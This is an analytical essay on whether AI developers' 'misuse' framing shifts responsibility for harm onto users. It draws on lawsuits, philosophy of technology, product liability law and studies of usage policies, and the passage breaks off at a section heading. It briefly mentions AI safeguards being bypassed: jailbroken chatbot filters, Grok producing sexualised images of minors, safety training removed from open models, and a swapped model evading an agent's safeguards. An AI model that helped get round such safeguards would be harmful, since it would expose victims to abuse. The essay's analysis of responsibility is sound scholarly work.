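# Misuse framing as a way to shift responsibility from AI developers to users

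## What the charge says and the terms it needs

Misuse framing describes harm done with artificial intelligence as the act of a user who chose a bad goal, used an AI system to pursue it, and is responsible for the result. Companies that build AI systems often describe harm this way, as do some of their defenders in politics and the press. Critics reply that this description suits the companies because it shifts blame, legal liability and the work of preventing harm from the firm that designed the system to the people who use it. Several lawsuits now before American courts depend partly on which side is right.

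A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 shows how the same harm can be described in two ways. Two men died. The man charged with their murders, who pleaded not guilty, had asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, questions, and in May 2026 the widow of one of the victims sued OpenAI. In a statement in FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*, OpenAI's spokesman called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes, and said the company keeps working to detect harmful intent and "limit misuse". According to Fortune (2026), he also said that ChatGPT had given factual answers anyone could find on the public internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. The widow said OpenAI "put their profits over our safety and it killed my husband".

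In its account, OpenAI describes a person with a harmful purpose and its own general work on safeguards. It does not say whether the person's questions, read together, revealed that purpose, or what OpenAI had decided ChatGPT should do if they did. The public availability of the facts is relevant to whether the shooting would have happened anyway, but does not settle whether the company took reasonable care.

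The widow's sentence doesn't mention the gunman or address whether ChatGPT's answers made any difference. It comes from a bereaved person's press statement and should not be read as a legal pleading. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the answers made no difference, since a basic search would have turned up the same information. It adds that a chatbot that refused all questions about guns or past shootings would fail the many people who ask for neutral or good reasons.

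### The charge in steps

The dispute predates the lawsuits. In early 2023 Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who campaigns for AI regulation, warned that users could easily get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to produce misinformation with fake references. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund replied sarcastically. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's interpretation at the time, Solana meant that a person who deliberately breaks a chatbot's filters should blame himself, just as he would with a text editor.

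People in several professions have since made the charge. The AI ethics researchers Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado make it in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025). Legal scholars make versions of it when they ask what AI companies owe to people outside the conversation. Plaintiffs' lawyers build cases on it. *ChatGPT will see you now*, an article written for them in Advocate Magazine, treats harm to ChatGPT's users as the foreseeable result of OpenAI's design choices. Governments have begun to make the charge too. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

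Maitra and colleagues take one of their examples from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 8 May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that OpenAI wanted to give adult users a lot of freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). Senator Eric Schmitt had been asking about European limits on online speech, and Altman promised "some guardrails" in the same answer. In that context the remark is an unremarkable statement about free expression, and Altman did not say who should pay when a user hurts someone. Critics still have a reason to quote it, because it links the word "tool" with the user's responsibility, and because on the same day, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*, Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous".

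Set out as an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. The developer calls its AI system a tool.
2. When someone comes to harm, the developer calls what happened misuse.
3. The developer's own rules settle what counts as misuse.
4. The user broke those rules, so the user answers for the harm.
5. The developer's design choices drop out of view.

Step 1 resembles the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and until recently a White House adviser on AI, has made a similar argument about companies. The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* quotes a podcast interview in which he said that Microsoft is not liable when a money launderer uses Excel, and that AI companies should not take the blame for criminals either. The reason he gave was that developers cannot know exactly how people use their products.

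Steps 1 and 2 can be true as descriptions. ChatGPT is a tool in an ordinary sense, and anyone who plans a murder with it misuses it. The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. If the user did wrong, the user is responsible, but it does not follow that nobody else is. That conclusion needs the further premise that responsibility for a harm comes in a fixed amount, so that whatever the user bears, the developer does not. This premise looks poor. A hotel that leaves its master key on the front desk has been careless, even though a thief who uses the key is also responsible for the theft.

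Critics would say that misuse framing can shift responsibility to users without anyone saying so, by changing what people pay attention to. Maitra and colleagues point to studies of the climate debate in which talk of individual virtue crowded out talk of collective action. Those studies are about climate, and whether people reason about AI in the same way is a separate empirical question.

Step 3 is the most specific to AI. A car comes with a manual, and traffic law defines bad driving. The Algorithmic Bridge observed in 2023 that chatbots had arrived with neither, so nobody outside the company that made one could say with authority what proper use was. The company's list of forbidden uses fills that gap. TechSpot reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, called ChatGPT "a defective product" in their lawsuit, and that OpenAI relied partly on its own terms in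 its answer. For step 4, critics cite Elon Musk and his company X, who blamed users for illegal content from the chatbot Grok, according to QOSHE's opinion column *When AI Platforms Blame Users, Who Is Responsible For The Harm?* (2026).

### Two senses of misuse

"Misuse" can mean using an AI system to cause harm or using it in a way its developer forbids. Many acts are both, so the two senses are easy to confuse, but a developer can forbid harmless uses and permit harmful ones. In 2025 Altman announced looser restrictions for ChatGPT, including erotica for verified adults. Such a change makes a forbidden request permissible without changing what harm, if any, it does. Conversely, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and files the invented ones it supplies harms the client but may not have broken any of the developer's rules.

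In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". They sort risks by the defences that work against them, and say that their categories overlap and leave things out.

Once the paper has classed a risk as misuse, it gives the developer a list of jobs: test the model for dangerous capabilities, train it to refuse, monitor for attackers, restrict risky capabilities to vetted users, and guard the model against theft. This complicates the charge, because here the label adds to the developer's work. The paper deals only with harm on a scale that threatens humanity, so it doesn't show how the same company would speak about a single death. Still, critics have to show how using the word in a press statement or a courtroom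 shifts responsibility to users, rather than treat the word itself as the offence.

Another definition turns on who supplies the harmful goal. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) the user brings the objective and AI assistance changes what that user can accomplish. The paper writes this as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where the user's effective capability depends on what the user could do alone, what the AI system can do, and the outside access available to the assisted user. The formula is a sketch with no numbers behind it, and the paper does not assume that AI always helps. It is handy for locating disagreements, though. Reason's claim about the Florida shooting amounts to saying that the AI term added next to nothing. That may be so in one case and false in another, and it is the term over which the developer has most control.

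Misuse differs from misalignment in where the harmful aim comes from. A misused system may do exactly what a person with bad intentions tells it to, whereas a misaligned system itself pursues harmful ends that its developer did not intend.

The developer is the company that builds an AI model and usually offers it to the public. The user is whoever uses the system, not necessarily a lone criminal. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) opens with a lawsuit in which families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to deny care that physicians had approved. Those patients were third-party victims, people harmed by someone else's use of an AI system whose terms they never agreed to. The two men in Florida were also third-party victims. Raine was both user and victim, and the term "bad actors" fits a case like that poorly.

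### What "responsibility" can mean

The charge is that misuse framing shifts responsibility from AI developers to users. "Responsibility" here can mean at least three different things. Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly and deserves reproach. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. A duty to prevent harm is the job of making sure the harm does not happen, regardless of who would deserve the blame if it did.

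Blame, causal responsibility and the responsibility that goes with a role do not always go together. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a tool-maker builds an AI agent that probes computer systems for weaknesses, and fits it with the best available safeguards against attacking the wrong targets. Later, someone replaces the agent's language model with a more capable one, which gets past the safeguards, though the tool-maker's own work has not changed. The paper concludes that the case for blaming the tool-maker weakens, because blame ordinarily requires the ability to foresee a harm and the power to stop it. The tool-maker's causal part in the harm may remain, along with some of the responsibility that goes with the role.

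Liability can also shift by itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers from tort claims (civil suits by injured people) when a user's misuse of a frontier model causes harm. Developers could still be held liable under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes, and for harm from their own internal use of a model. If a legislature passed such a rule, a victim's family could still blame the developer, perhaps with good reason, but could no longer sue it in tort for harm caused by a user's misuse.

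ChatGPT carries a small notice that it can make mistakes and that people should check important information. Maitra and colleagues count this as burden-shifting. If they are right, the task of checking has shifted to users without any court ruling or any accusation against anyone.

A developer can also have a duty to prevent harm even when the user is to blame for it. The usual legal model is the Tarasoff case, recounted in a legal scholar's commentary in Fortune (2026). In 1969 a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did. California's highest court later held that a therapist can owe a duty to protect the person in danger. The court could hold this without considering the therapist as guilty as the killer. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that AI firms should have a comparable duty to protect or warn, starting from OpenAI's disclosure that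 it had known of a Canadian user's concerning behaviour and suspended her account in June 2025.

### Effect and motive

Saying that misuse framing shifts responsibility is a claim about its effect, while saying that developers use it in order to shift responsibility is a claim about their motive. Critics tend to treat these as the same claim. For example, an article in Tech Policy Press describes disclosures that are "supposed to" shift liability from AI companies to their users.

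Either claim can be true without the other. A warning label that an engineer wrote in good faith may still leave users with a risk they cannot manage, and a company may want to shift the blame but fail. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, lawyers at BakerHostetler, write in *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) that by the time an AI case reaches trial, disclaimers and licensing terms get little attention and jurors hear that the company chose speed over safety. If that is typical, the framing does little to protect developers before a jury, even if they hoped it would.

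The two claims also need different evidence. Evidence of effect would include how people apportion blame after hearing one description or the other, and how courts rule. Evidence of motive would include internal documents, or a pattern in which companies drop the framing whenever it stops benefiting them. A company's interest in the framing proves little about motive by itself, because people often believe what is convenient for them. Altman acknowledged having both an interest and a belief at the Senate hearing, though on the separate subject of American companies winning with their products. He said he was "talking my book a little bit" and that he really did believe it.

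### The legal vocabulary

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. Whether it covers chatbots is disputed. The Center for Assurance Research and Engineering (2026), at George Mason University, notes that a well-developed and sometimes punitive body of law applies if a court decides that a chatbot is a "product". The center also records the opposing view that a chatbot is closer to a neutral information service or an expression of ideas.

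If a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff can allege three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault that makes one item differ from its design, such as a crack in a bottle. This category fits chatbots poorly, since users of a given version mostly get the same model. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger the maker knew or should have known about. Under strict liability, which most American states recognise for defective products, the plaintiff need not prove that the maker was careless. Negligence is a separate claim that requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm.

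Misuse framing conflicts with product law over design. Ulmer and colleagues list among the plaintiffs' standard themes that the harm came "not from misuse but from design choice". This treats misuse and design as alternatives, as misuse framing does when it blames the user, but the law does not require a choice between them. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* summarises a design claim as one in which the product injures someone "when used as intended". Under that wording, a developer who can define the intended use already has most of a defence. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the established duty more broadly, as including design against reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong uses that a maker could expect. Under this wording, a rule against some use may even hurt the developer, because it shows that the company had thought of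 that use.

Under comparative fault, a court can divide the damages according to each party's share of the blame. A developer may avoid liability entirely if the user's act counts as a superseding cause. This is a later event, such as an unforeseeable crime, that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The plaintiff will argue that a careful designer would have planned for that very crime.

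## The argument that AI is a neutral tool

The neutral-tool argument holds that a technology has no aims of its own, so responsibility for harm lies with whoever uses it. Without this claim, calling an AI system a tool excuses nobody. The best-known version is the National Rifle Association's slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". The philosopher Andrew Feenberg uses the slogan in *On Guns and other Devices* to illustrate the common belief that technologies merely serve our goals. After the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, an essay on The Society Pages called it one form of a wider Silicon Valley belief that serves to absolve the people who create technology.

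Written out as an argument, the slogan comes to something like this:

1. A gun has no aims or values. It works equally well for a murderer and for someone defending her home.
2. The person holding the gun decides what to do with it.
3. Whoever decides how to use a thing is responsible for the result, and nobody else is.
4. So the shooter is responsible for a shooting, and the company that made the gun is not.

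The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is used to place responsibility on the shooter alone. Philosophers of technology have mostly debated the claim that guns have no values, but the conclusion depends just as much on the unstated assumption that nobody else is responsible. Hardly anyone blames the gun itself, and the slogan's contrast between guns and people doesn't exclude the people who run gun companies.

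### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014) gives the fullest philosophical defence of the view that artefacts contain no values. Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* rejects that view but sets out Pitt's reasoning carefully. Pitt argues that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the artefacts. Since people can't, he concludes that artefacts contain values only in a trivial sense or not at all.

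Pitt argues that objects don't contain values, because a value is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs and an object can't endorse anything. He asks the reader to find the value in the blueprint of a road bridge. The reader can point to the bridge's height, but that is one number among many, and nothing on the page marks it as anyone's moral view. The finished bridge is bricks and pavement. Pitt also asks whose values a university football stadium would contain, since the president sees prestige in it and the players see a career.

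Pitt's "trivial sense" matters to the question of responsibility. Miller illustrates it with an engineer who must choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, less certain one. The engineer has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, which is partly a judgement about what matters. Pitt accepts that the ceiling then reflects this judgement, but calls this trivial because all human decisions involve values. Yet in a lawsuit over a collapsed ceiling, that judgement would be the central issue. An AI developer makes a similar judgement when it decides how many harmless questions its chatbot may refuse in order to catch a dangerous one.

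Pitt also has a moral motive, because he thinks people who deny neutrality want to blame machines for their own choices. Miller answers that weapons companies also use neutrality to escape responsibility, by claiming that they only provide tools. Both have a point, and Pitt's rule against blaming the machine applies to everyone, including AI companies, which can't blame a model for their own choices any more than a gunman can blame his gun.

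### Replies from Winner, Latour and others

Pitt took his bridge example from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which argues that building something can settle a political question. Some bridges over the parkways on Long Island, New York, had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses chose the height to keep buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who travelled on them, off the parkways. Historians have disputed this story, as Miller acknowledges.

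Winner also describes a Chicago factory that spent about $500,000 in the 1880s on moulding machines that made worse castings than its skilled workers did, at a higher cost. The owner abandoned the machines after three years, by which time they had destroyed the workers' union. Another example is a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California, which cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone, though as far as Winner knew, nobody thought this was the result of a plot.

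In the bridge and harvester cases, people suffered even though motorists drove on the parkways and farmers picked tomatoes just as the technology was meant to be used. There was no misuser to blame, so the neutral-tool argument doesn't identify who was responsible. But a shooting does have a culprit, so these examples are only an indirect reply to the gun slogan. Winner's distinction between deciding whether to build a thing and deciding afterwards which features to give it is more helpful there. Someone who is glad that chatbots exist can still object to how one of them handles questions about ammunition.

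In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour rejects both the NRA's slogan and its opposite, "Guns kill people". He argues that a person and a gun together make a new actor, whose goal may differ from the one the person started with. Someone who wanted only to injure an enemy may want to kill once he is holding a gun. Latour concludes that all the people and things involved in an act share responsibility for it.

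That conclusion is hard to apply, because a gun can't pay damages or feel remorse, and a court that gave it 30% of the blame would have nobody to collect from. Latour gets closer to a practical point when he redescribes the gun as something the gun lobby puts into children's hands, because the lobby is an institution and can be held responsible for what it did.

Whether holding a gun changes what people want is partly a question of fact. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, thinks a gun makes its holder a potential gunman and the adversary a potential victim, though he does not deny human responsibility. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it made him feel like a superhero and that he would have fired it sooner or later.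 These experiences differ too much to support a general claim about what guns do to people.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a design makes some acts easier, and that easier acts happen more often. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* points out that guns are more biased towards killing than pillows are, although people have used pillows to smother relatives. Latour notes that even the NRA has to admit that a gun speeds up a killing. If killing takes less time and effort, some people who would otherwise have given up or calmed down will go through with it, even if their characters stay the same.

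Design can also make harm less likely without improving anyone's character. FutureLearn, an online course provider, uses Latour's example of the speed bump. A driver who doesn't care about pedestrians still slows down to protect the car's suspension. Safeguards on AI systems are likewise meant to reduce harm from users whose intentions stay bad.

Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform some value-laden function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A park bench with high bars between the seats embodies hostility to homeless people, because the bars are there to stop anyone lying down. If this test extends to software, an app that only turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes would easily meet it. A general chatbot mostly would not, because the abilities that help a poisoner also help a chemistry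 student. The more general a system is, the fewer values it embodies by this test, but its developer's responsibility does not depend on the result.

### Why neutrality does not settle responsibility

Even if Pitt is right that artefacts contain no values, their makers can still be at fault. Suppose a company puts rat poison in lemonade bottles, with no label or childproof cap, and sells one to a man who has just said he means to kill his wife. The company has failed in its duties in design, warning and sale, and none of these failures depends on the poison having values or aims.

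A technology can also be non-neutral without its maker being to blame for its misuse. Miller cites the view that sea dikes embody the value of safety because their purpose is to protect people from floods. If that is correct, dikes are not neutral, but the engineer who built a dike still isn't to blame if someone pushes a rival off it. Critics of AI developers therefore lose very little by conceding that AI is neutral, because a developer would still have to show that it took reasonable care.

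Miller considers a similar argument, in which a defender of neutrality tells engineers not to build something because they should expect people to use it for evil. He thinks this is a weaker reason than the thing being evil by design, because it lets expected good uses count in the thing's favour. His example of something evil by design is a death camp, where no benefit should count. The weaker reason seems to me the right one for AI systems.

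Chatbots have many good uses, so a developer has to weigh the harm a precaution would prevent against the burden it would put on ordinary users.

Showing that a tool is neutral isn't enough to clear its maker of blame. The argument also needs some fact about the maker. The maker may have been unable to foresee the harm, or unable to reasonably prevent it. A legislature may also have exempted the maker from liability, as Congress did when it gave American gun makers a statutory immunity. They would hardly have needed that immunity if the neutrality of guns had been enough to protect them.

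### Motors, laptops and general-purpose models

People who defend AI developers usually stress how many uses a model has. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng did so in a 2024 letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*. The letter opposed SB-1047, a California bill that he said could make developers liable if someone used their models to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He called the motor a technology and the blender an application, and argued that the law should regulate applications. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs.

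Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. He compared model makers with the makers of web browsers, calculators and word processors, and warned that only big companies with well-funded legal teams could survive such liability. California's governor vetoed the bill, and Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

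Ng is right that nobody knows how to build a model that people can't misuse. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes the same point with the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can do little except make toast. The paper adds that developers can still constrain particular uses, though no single method will block every harmful one. Those constraints are worth adding even if some people get around them.

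The motor analogy has other problems. Ng imagines a law that makes the manufacturer liable whenever anyone uses a motor harmfully. That would be a terrible law, but a duty to take reasonable care is much less demanding, and motor makers already have one. The analogy also fits some AI companies better than others. Ng defines an application as a specific implementation of a technology that meets particular customer needs. A company that publishes a bare model for others to build on resembles a motor maker, but one that puts its model into a chatbot, writes the chatbot's instructions and offers it to the public has made something closer to an application, like the blender.

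In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), Ng calls "laptop safety" an obviously flawed notion, arguing that only the use of a laptop can be safe or unsafe. But Ng also concedes that the way an aeroplane is built can make it unsafe even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Whether a given chatbot is more like the laptop or the aeroplane depends on how it behaves, not on whether it has many uses.

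Ng chose his words deliberately, and wrote that language shapes thought. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found that AI professionals frame AI in different ways partly to work out who is responsible for its effects on society. One of the main disputes they identify is whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a mind. Their study drew on 57 interviews from 2021 and 2023 and millions of news articles and social media posts. It shows that word choice is linked to questions of responsibility, but not that calling AI a "tool" makes anyone blame developers less.

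In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder ask why the existence of other uses should cancel a provider's responsibility for a technology's harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when the appeal to generality is persuasive, and use them to analyse generative AI. On this approach, "general-purpose" can't be a complete excuse by itself, because its force varies with the circumstances.

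In American copyright law, a provider's liability for its customers' copying depends partly on the product's uses and partly on the provider's own conduct. A provider can often escape liability if its product has substantial lawful uses. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, this holds even when the provider knows that some customers infringe, so long as it does not steer them towards infringement.

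Railways and telephone companies had a different excuse, which was that as common carriers they had to serve everyone. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a court's view that a railway could not turn away a passenger on the grounds that its staff believed he was travelling to commit an offence. Courts did not hold such companies responsible for their customers' purposes because the companies had no power to police them. AI developers do refuse customers and requests, so they can't use this excuse unless they give up the power to refuse.

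### One forged picture, three tools

Someone who wants to ruin a town councillor with a fake photograph of her taking an envelope of cash could draw it with a pen, assemble it in a photo editor or ask an image model for it. The pen comparison came up in the dispute over Grok's image editor, and it is a fair place to start because the forger's aim and the finished picture can be the same with all three tools.

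| | Pen | Photo editor | Image model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the skill? | The forger | Mostly the forger, with help from the software | Mostly the model |
| Who produces the content? | The forger, line by line | The forger, from existing photographs | The model, from the forger's description |
| Can the maker refuse a request? | No | Rarely, and only for content the software can recognise | Yes, though it will make mistakes |
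| Can the maker change the product after sale? | No | Yes, through updates | Yes, for every user at once |

Very few people can draw a picture that passes for a photograph, and those who can need a long time. With a photo editor, anyone who can find suitable pictures and match the lighting can make a fake. With an image model, a forger only needs to describe the scene. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) uses "leverage" for a technology's power to make difficult tasks easier and "accessibility" for a lack of barriers to using it, and finds that generative AI has both. It adds that people can easily share prompts. Unlike someone skilled at drawing, a forger who finds wording that works can send the method to a thousand strangers.

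A forger using an image model may specify only a councillor, an envelope and a car park, and the model fills in the faces, shadows and brickwork that a forger with a pen would have to decide line by line. How well the model does this depends partly on what its developer trained it on. Grimmelmann (2024), summarising an essay he wrote with the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, says that a model, unlike a video recorder, is better at producing some outputs than others. The essay is about copyright, and the developer's choices it considers concern which training data a model memorises and whether the finished system repeats it. But a model's skill at drawing a particular politician plausibly depends on similar choices.

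A pen maker has no contact with a forger after the sale, whereas a company that runs an image model receives each request before the picture exists and can decline it. If the company learns that people are forging pictures of councillors, it can change the system for everybody. This control is the biggest difference between the pen and the model, but it depends on how the developer releases the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can run copies that the developer can't monitor or recall. Ng notes that no known defence stops users from retraining an open model to remove its safety training. Such a model is much more like a pen in the last two rows of the table, although its developer chose to release it that way.

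However much of the work the tool does, the forger is equally guilty in all three cases.

Replacing the pen analogy with one that treats the image model as an artist commissioned to forge a picture would be a mistake. A human artist who knew the purpose would be an accomplice, but a court can't convict a model, and the model's developer usually knows nothing about the particular request. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) warns against treating any one analogy for generative AI as definitive, since the same system can resemble a search engine, a library and an author.

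### What a model cannot see

The power to refuse is useful only if the system can tell which requests to refuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that it often can't. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer who wanted to be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email would therefore have to stop it from writing emails at all.

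They find the same difficulty with homework and disinformation. A model lacks the information to determine whether an essay question is an assignment, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true stories and add the misleading context later. So they think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

They allow exceptions for content that is wrong whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. At first they also listed intimate images made without consent. A reader objected that the model can't determine whether the person consented. They agreed, but added that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing all emails is hard to justify. This shows that a developer can still act when its model lacks context, by refusing a whole category of requests even though some are innocent.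 For example, it could refuse to generate realistic pictures of real councillors taking bribes, though this would also block some satire.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it. This view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the two titles suggest, since they say that training models to refuse isn't useless.

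Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives a developer a good excuse when its model writes an ordinary-looking email for a user who turns out to be a fraudster, but much less of one when the user has stated a harmful purpose or the developer can see a pattern across many requests. They say themselves that a company hosting a model can identify malicious use afterwards far more easily than it can build safety into the model, because an account may have made hundreds of queries. In the Florida State case, then, what all the questions together would have shown OpenAI, and when, matters more than whether each question looked innocent.

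A developer can also have a reason not to test thoroughly how its model could help an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such testing may reveal a danger the company cannot prevent. The company would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks. They recommend that outsiders lead this testing instead.

Ng cites Narayanan and Kapoor to support his claim that safety is a property of applications, not models. They agree with him, but they don't think this clears developers of responsibility. They argue that companies profit from the good uses of AI and so have a moral obligation to bear some of the costs that harmful uses impose on everyone else. In 2024 they thought there was no legal tool to make companies do this.

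## How usage policies define misuse

A usage policy is a binding list of things people may not do with an AI system. A developer can use it to forbid fraud even if the model can't tell a fraudster's email from an honest one. When "misuse" means forbidden use, it covers whatever the developer puts on that list.

### From a list to a suspended account

The developer usually writes the list of prohibited uses alone. Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that users and outside partners have no say in it. A large business customer may be able to negotiate looser terms, but an individual has to accept the list or go without the product.

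The developer then makes the list binding. A company that runs its own chatbot does this through its terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that includes the usage policy, and people accept it by using Claude, the company's chatbot. A company that publishes a model's weights for download uses the licence instead. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who uses the model to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Many developers also publish a "model card", which describes a model and may list unsuitable uses but isn't a contract.

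The developer then trains the model to refuse some of what the list forbids. Klyman cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company describes removing some erotic material from the training data and teaching the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Refusals don't match the written rules exactly. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked does not by itself mean that a user has broken a rule. A model may also answer a request that the rules forbid.

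The last step is punishment. Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes automated and human review, followed by notices to the user. After repeated violations, Google may restrict the person's whole Google account, a heavy penalty for someone who keeps years of email there. Users can appeal Google's decisions.

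Almost all of these rules bind users and commit the developer to very little. In the first days of 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* reported that Grok had made sexualised images of minors, "in apparent violation of its own acceptable use policy". But a usage policy forbids people to use a chatbot to make such images and doesn't promise that the chatbot will refuse. If it complies, only the person who asked has breached the policy.

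### What Klyman counted

Klyman's study is the best baseline for what these policies contain. It covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Nineteen of the developers had their headquarters in the United States, and 12 had published the weights of their main models. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed every distinct prohibition, and then checked all 30 policies against the list, counting a match only if the wording was nearly identical.

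The common list had 127 restrictions. Anthropic had 69, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had only 6. Developers that published their weights averaged 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for those that kept them closed.

Open developers have longer lists of banned uses on average, even though they have less chance of catching a rule-breaker. Klyman's explanations include that a ban is less of a burden if nobody expects the developer to enforce it, and that many open developers copy standard licences from one another. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group (the standard deviations were 15.1 and 13.5), so it is poor evidence that open developers pad their lists.

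A long list of prohibited content is not necessarily stricter than a short one, because all 30 policies also forbid illegal content, which covers much of what a short list leaves out. Klyman also found that more policies named misinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21), and suggests that some developers may care more about political and reputational risk than about harm. But the general ban on illegal content already covers child sexual abuse material, whereas a lot of misinformation is legal, so a developer who wants to forbid it has to name it.

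The rules on competition are better evidence that developers write these lists partly for themselves. Sixteen of the 30 developers barred customers from building a competing service, and six more barred them from training other models on the system's output, while only four named content that promotes eating disorders. A start-up that trains a small model on a chatbot's answers may take some business from the developer, but that does not by itself make it a bad actor.

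Blanket bans also prohibit useful work. In Klyman's example, Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model banned uses that risked injury, including the operation of "heavy machinery", without defining the term. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands would plausibly have broken the rule. Bans on drug-related content can likewise hinder charities that try to make drug use less dangerous.

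### The person at risk of self-harm

Klyman argues that usage policies misallocate responsibility. A company's lawyers read the policy and adjust what the company does, but the average individual is unlikely to change their behaviour much. The policy still makes that individual responsible for keeping a model's output within the rules, which the developer is often better placed to do. Klyman also points to indemnity clauses, in which users promise to cover the developer's losses.

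Klyman's main example is self-harm. Holding users responsible may be workable when they maliciously spread self-harm material. But someone who asks a chatbot for help hurting themselves breaks the same rule, so the policy treats a person it should protect as a wrongdoer.

The example still fits in late 2026. Anthropic forbids promoting or facilitating self-harm and gives "soliciting methods" as an instance, which on a plain reading describes a suicidal person's question. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the developer of Grok, bans critically harming human life, "yours or anyone else's". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using its services for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates self-harm. None of the four makes an exception for a user in danger.

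Such rules can reasonably be defended because Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who sends input to its models, including businesses that build products on Claude, and a business planning an app to coach people in self-harm ought to be banned from doing so. But the developer could ban only building or spreading such material, and still train the model to withhold methods from everyone. A frightened teenager who asked for them would still be refused, but would not have broken a rule. The wording has practical consequences, because OpenAI relied partly on its terms when Adam Raine's parents sued.

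Asking for help can also break rules on subjects other than self-harm. According to Somantix Ledger, a small site that tracks changes in such policies, the terms for Meta's consumer assistant forbid users to solicit medical, financial or legal advice. Read literally, this rule covers even a question about a rash. A recent revision dropped "psychological" from the list of forbidden types of advice.

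Klyman's coding shows what developers forbid, but it was not designed to test who gets blamed when something goes wrong. The claim that policies shift responsibility therefore rests on the argument and the examples.

### The policies in late 2026

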